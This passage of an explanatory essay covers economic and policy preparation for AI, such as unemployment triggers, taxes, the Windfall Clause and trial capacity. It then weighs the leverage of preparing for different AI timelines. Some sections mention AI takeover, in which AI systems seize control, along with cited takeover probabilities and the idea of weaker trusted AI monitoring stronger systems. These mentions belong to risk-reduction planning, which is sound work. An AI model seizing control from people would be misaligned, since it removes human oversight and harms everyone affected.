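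They could also decide in advance when payments should start. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The first round would cost about 0.7 per cent of GDP, or roughly $600 per American today. Sahm designed this for recessions, but sudden job losses from AI would also trigger the payments.

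Some existing triggers would work badly if AI kept unemployment high for years. The main federal rule for extending unemployment benefits in a state requires the unemployment rate among insured workers to be at least 5 per cent and at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. If that rate rose from 4 to 8 per cent and stayed there, the extra weeks of support would eventually end because the rate would no longer be higher than in previous years, even though jobs were still scarce. The unemployment rate can also leave out people who stop looking for work or accept lower wages. A second trigger based on the share of working-age adults with jobs would cover some of them.

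### Taxes when wages fall

More than 80 per cent of US federal revenue comes from personal income and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. Suppose workers earn $60 of every $100 of output and pay 30 per cent in tax, while owners of capital earn $40 and pay 15 per cent. The government collects $24. If AI raises output to $110 but workers' share falls to 40 per cent, the government collects only $23.10, just as more people need help. If output instead doubled to $200, revenue would rise to $42 even if workers' share still fell to 40 per cent. The budget is therefore most at risk if AI replaces workers without making the economy much larger.

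Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, suggest that governments rely more on consumption taxes as wages shrink. A tax on spending still raises money when people live on dividends or government payments. If AI systems eventually used much of the economy's output, for example to build more AI, taxes on human spending would no longer be enough, and governments might have to tax those systems directly.

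Companies could also promise to share extraordinary profits before anyone knows which of them will earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that companies sign a binding commitment to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits become very large relative to the world economy. As with the deal between rival countries, signatures are easiest to get while no one knows who will benefit most. The commitment would not replace taxes, because the companies most likely to earn such profits could refuse to sign.

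### More room to test inventions

Governments could also prepare to use good inventions sooner. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several Covid treatments at once in ordinary hospitals, using a simple shared procedure. Within about three months, it had enrolled more than 11,500 patients at over 175 hospitals and shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients.

A permanent network of hospitals could begin new trials without recruiting and training each site from scratch. For a drug like rentosertib, cutting enrolment from 26 months to six would shorten the remaining path to approval from 48 months to 28. Covid was unusually easy to study because hospitals were full of patients and doctors could see results within weeks. Trials for rarer diseases would need hospitals in several countries.

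Faster approval would help less unless testing capacity grew too. For rentosertib, halving the wait for the regulator's decision would save only three months. If AI produced several times as many good drug candidates, regulators would also need more staff to avoid a backlog of applications.

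## How would one prepare for a later speed-up, or for an unknown date?

If research doesn't speed up sharply until 2035 or 2045, people will have time for preparations that can't produce results by 2027, such as training a new generation of researchers. But they know less about the world they are preparing for, since nobody can say in 2026 who will govern the United States in 2035 or which companies will lead AI development. Because the date is unknown, they also have to decide how to divide their effort among the possible dates.

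### Three possible dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, compares worlds in which AI fully takes over AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | Very likely the United States | Probably the United States, possibly China | Either, with about equal chances |
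| Leading developers | Today's leading companies | Today's leaders, newer companies or a government project | Hard to predict |
| Use of AI | Limited outside software | Spreading for a decade | Part of most of the economy |
| Change afterwards | Very fast, mostly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

A later speed-up would probably bring slower change. If improvements in AI are hard to find, AI will take longer to become able to do all the research, and will improve more slowly after that. AI is also likely to take over the software feedback loop before the slower ones, so an acceleration that starts late is more likely to depend on building chip factories. Governments would then have more warning, and perhaps a long period when they could prepare with the help of AI about as capable as a person.

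In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord lists other ways 2035 could differ from today. A stock market crash might have wiped out today's leading AI companies. American export controls might have pushed China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Unemployment might be above 10 per cent, which would change what voters want from AI laws. People who warned about AI might have lost credibility after years without a disaster.

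Ord concludes that people who take late dates seriously should be more open to ideas that seem politically impossible now. They should also be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs a government or an AI company, and should spend less time following AI news.

### What becomes worth doing

Taylor and MacAskill give several examples of actions whose value depends on the date.

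| Action | When it helps most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in detail how to use existing safety techniques | Early | Developers will probably still use similar AI systems |
| Investing in today's leading AI companies | Early | Their shares could crash, or rivals could overtake them |
| Introducing school and university students to AI safety | Late | Students need years to become useful |
| Supporting candidates for state or junior national office | Late | They can later win more powerful offices |
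| Building up AI safety research in China | Late | It takes a long time, and China is more likely to lead |

Ord adds other slow investments, such as founding an organisation, doing a PhD or working up to a senior job in government. About ten years ago, he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to start a field called AI governance. Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and governments compete for their advice. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined.

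Such projects can achieve a lot because they grow. Taylor and MacAskill say that effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If that growth continued from 2027, its resources would be two to six times as large by 2035 and about six to 55 times as large by 2045.

The upper figure is hard to believe, since few movements grow by 25 per cent a year for 18 years. Resources can also disappear. According to a footnote in *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, the forum version of the same note, donors had committed $46 billion to the movement by 2021. That included $16.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed the following year.

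### If no acceleration comes

AI might also never restore accelerating growth, or might do so only after most people now alive have died. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a one in four chance that AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge work arrives after 2045, if ever. He includes in that figure the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". Even if such AI arrived by then, bottlenecks could keep growth close to normal.

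Without a speed-up, ageing and eventually shrinking populations would leave fewer people to do research. If growth in income per person fell to the 0.3 per cent a year that Jones considers the lasting part of American growth, incomes would take about 230 years to double, compared with 35 years at the current rate. Pensions and care for older people would also compete with research for public money.

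The quickest response would be to put more of the existing population into research. With λ = 1 and β = 3, doubling the number of researchers would eventually make incomes about 26 per cent higher than otherwise, a large but one-time gain.

Better education would add researchers without requiring more births. It would probably add the most in poorer countries, where many talented children never get the chance to become scientists. Richer countries could fund scholarships and laboratories there, or make it easier for researchers to immigrate.

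Supporting families is slower, because a child born in 2030 would start a research career in about 2055. Policies such as parental leave and cheaper childcare and housing therefore have to begin decades before they can affect technology. They may also have little effect on birth rates. South Korea has spent heavily on such policies for about twenty years and still has one of the lowest birth rates in the world.

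Many of these measures would be worthwhile even if AI did speed up research. Cheaper childcare helps parents immediately, and more scientists and laboratories could ease the shortage of testing that already holds back AI-generated ideas. Training students for routine research tasks is riskier, because AI may be able to do those tasks before they graduate.

### How leverage works

How to divide effort among possible dates depends on both the probability of each date and its leverage, which is how much a given effort achieves if that date turns out to be right. A less likely date might offer a much better chance to help than a likely one that leaves little anyone could change.

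Taylor and MacAskill calculate it separately for two goals. One is to prevent AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The other is to improve what happens if people stay in control, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover

value of improving the future = improvement × chance of avoiding takeover

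Preventing AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then controls everything, and a plan for sharing power fairly is useless if AI takes over first, so the value of working on either goal depends on whether other people achieve the other. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 50 per cent with an early speed-up and 80 per cent with a late one, the same improvement in how fairly power is shared would be worth 1.6 times as much with the late speed-up.

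This is the main reason Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people working to improve the future focus on late dates. By then, more people will have worked on AI safety, and slower change should make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. But they note that today's models learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align with human values than whatever replaces them. They also can't tell whether larger improvements will be possible later, because researchers will understand the problems better but may have less influence if governments or Chinese companies lead AI development.

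For preventing takeover, they compare how good the future would probably be if AI didn't take over. They define success as getting close to the best possible future and estimate four probabilities, each assuming that AI hasn't taken over and everything in the rows above went well.

| Probability | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't gain control of nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
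| No war, pandemic or other catastrophe ruins the future | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They think carefully and bargain well with others | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 4.2% |

(The note gives 14 and 4.3 per cent for 2045, but its own figures multiply to 16 and 4.2.)

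Taylor and MacAskill both rate the 2035 case highest. They worry most about a small group seizing power during very fast change if the date is early, and they worry that China or another authoritarian country will lead if it is late. Lowering takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as lowering it by 1.3 points in the 2027 case on Taylor's figures, or by about 1.5 points on MacAskill's.

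Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately could plausibly beat that margin, so they should concentrate on early dates. Donors should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and new organisations need time to hire and train people. Later, donors might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers to work on safety.

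### How much of this is guesswork?

All the probabilities in the table are guesses. The first row has the most detailed reasoning, but it too is calculated from guesses. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10 per cent chance of gaining a lead nobody can challenge, with a 50 per cent risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. For the United States, the figures are 85 per cent and 22 per cent. The combined risk of extreme concentration of power is about 24 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance of avoiding it.

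Taylor and MacAskill call several of the other figures "illegible guesses", meaning they can't fully explain where the numbers came from. Their totals for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mostly because Taylor puts the chance that enough people with good values will have power at 57 per cent and MacAskill puts it at 16 per cent.

That disagreement matters less for choosing a date, because the choice depends only on how each author's figures change over time. But the advantage of 2035 comes almost entirely from the last two probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate. If those stayed at their 2027 values, the future would be only about 4 per cent better in the 2035 case on Taylor's figures, and 6 per cent better on MacAskill's. Taylor and MacAskill say that if they had made their estimates on another day, the early date might have looked best.

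Kapoor and Narayanan object more generally to this kind of number in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI can make vague intuitions look like measurements. They think a government that restricts people's freedom should explain why to the public, and that a forecaster's guess is not an adequate explanation. This is a strong objection to basing a law on one of these figures, but a weaker one to their use by a donor or a student, who has to choose somehow and can use rough numbers to check which assumptions matter.

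### The case for putting early dates first

Many people in AI safety think early dates deserve more effort than their probability alone would suggest. If AI takes over research in 2027, few people will have worked on the risks, so each person's work matters more. If it happens in 2045, governments and companies will probably have spent far more on safety. Preparing for an early date is also easier to plan, because researchers know which companies and methods their work has to fit.

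The danger may be greater too. Paul Christiano thinks AI could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *When you plan according to your AI timelines* suggests multiplying the probability of each date by p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster if AI arrives then. This weight is highest when p is 50 per cent, so a more dangerous date doesn't always offer more leverage. Suppose a project improves the odds of survival by a tenth. If the risk is 50 per cent, the project lowers it by 2.4 percentage points. If the risk is 10 or 90 per cent, the project lowers it by less than 1 point, because survival was already likely in the first case and very unlikely in the second.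 Christiano's coin flip would therefore put an early date close to the point of greatest leverage.

*Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 essay, applies leverage to a career choice. Someone could start a policy job in 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree that makes them 40 per cent more effective until 2036. The essay takes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third.

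| Period | Share of important decisions | Assumed leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

If starting work immediately is worth 100 points, getting the degree is worth 103 without the leverage adjustment and about 74 with it. The choice depends on the leverage figures, which come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question and, according to the essay, may be completely wrong. But the two options tie when the years before 2029 have 1.2 times the leverage of the next eight, and starting work immediately is better at any higher ratio, so the conclusion doesn't require a ratio close to three.

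Benjamin Todd made a similar argument in 2023, in reply to Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). Lawsen, a careers adviser, had used a public forecast to estimate that a career delayed by six years would keep about 45 per cent of its value, so a delay would still be worthwhile if it more than doubled someone's later impact. Todd argued that early work is worth more, partly because some research has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten years.

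Todd suggested that if early, medium and late dates were equally likely, the best division of effort might be 70, 15 and 15 per cent. That implies between four and five times as much leverage for early dates. Lawsen pointed out that some effects make later work more valuable. People who work just before advanced AI arrives will know much more about what it looks like, and experienced researchers become more useful when there are more newcomers to guide. PhD students also do research during their degrees, so a PhD isn't simply a delay.

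### Ord's book

Because experts continue to disagree, Ord thinks people should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates and plan for the whole range. A minister can't just pick the most convenient date, which Ord compares to a mayor ignoring a 20 per cent chance that the nearby volcano will erupt next year. Waiting for certainty won't work either, because the date will probably become clear only when it is too late to do much.

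He recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for early dates, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting late ones. *Timelines to what?* expresses less concern about this and says the field's current division of effort may be about right.

Ord uses his own work as an example. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He used to think there was no time left for another one, but in March 2026 he gave only a one in five chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years. If a book would be worthless once that happened, it would still have 80 per cent of the expected value it would have with no deadline.

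A quicker project that would help whenever AI arrived may still be a better choice than the book. The table shows how much more valuable the book would have to be, ignoring the deadline, to be worth choosing instead.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the book keeps | Times as valuable as the quick project, with equal leverage | If early dates have three times the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
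| 20% | 80% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 35% | 65% | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 65% | 35% | 2.9 | 6.6 |

Ord says people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that a project needing five to ten years would remain someone's best choice about half the time. Some of these projects would still be worth starting if the chance of an early arrival were 50 per cent instead of 20, but far fewer would be if early dates also had three times the leverage.

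### Dividing effort between two dates

Suppose a foundation employs 100 researchers and wants to divide them between preparing for AI that matches top experts before 2028 and preparing for it to arrive later. A simple rule is to multiply the probability of each date by its leverage and divide the researchers in proportion:

share for the early date = (early probability × early leverage) ÷ (the same product for both dates added together)

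In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 23 per cent chance that such AI would arrive before 2028. If preparing for an early arrival has 1.5 times the leverage of preparing for a later one, multiplying each probability by its leverage gives 34.5 for early and 77 for late. Dividing the 100 researchers in that proportion means 31 should prepare for the early date. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues gave probabilities between 35 and 65 per cent.

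| Chance of the early date | Early leverage half as high | Equal | 1.5 times as high | 3 times as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (August) | 13 | 23 | 31 | 47 |
| 35% (lowest in November) | 21 | 35 | 45 | 62 |
| 65% (highest in November) | 48 | 65 | 74 | 85 |

Three months of evidence could therefore raise the early share from 31 researchers to between 45 and 74. Disagreement about leverage matters just as much, since in August it could have put the early share anywhere from 13 to 47 with the same forecast. The lowest figures might suit a donor who can't find good uses for money quickly, and the highest an experienced safety team.

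Dividing effort in proportion to probability times leverage makes sense if each doubling of the number of researchers preparing for a date brings the same benefit. If the hundredth researcher helped as much as the first, the foundation should assign everyone to the date with the larger product. With 1.5 times the leverage on the early date, that would have meant preparing only for the late date in August and, at a probability of 50 per cent, only for the early one in November. Moving people between projects wastes some of their work, so a foundation shouldn't reorganise after every new forecast. A single person adds little to the worldwide total, and can do more good by preparing for whichever date others are neglecting.

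If 2028 begins without AI that matches top experts, all 100 researchers can prepare for later dates. Much of the work for 2040 can wait until then, as another comment in the LessWrong discussion points out. Slow investments can't wait, because a research field that needs ten years to grow won't be ready in 2038 if nobody starts it before 2030. The foundation could therefore give most of its late share to projects like these.

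Zvi Mowshowitz warns against plans that need more time than 2027 allows, and against plans that assume everything happens in 2027 and have no fallback. A safety team could follow this advice by working on today's models while training a few new researchers each year. The team would lose a little time to training if the speed-up came early, and would have people ready to work on whatever had replaced today's models if it came late.
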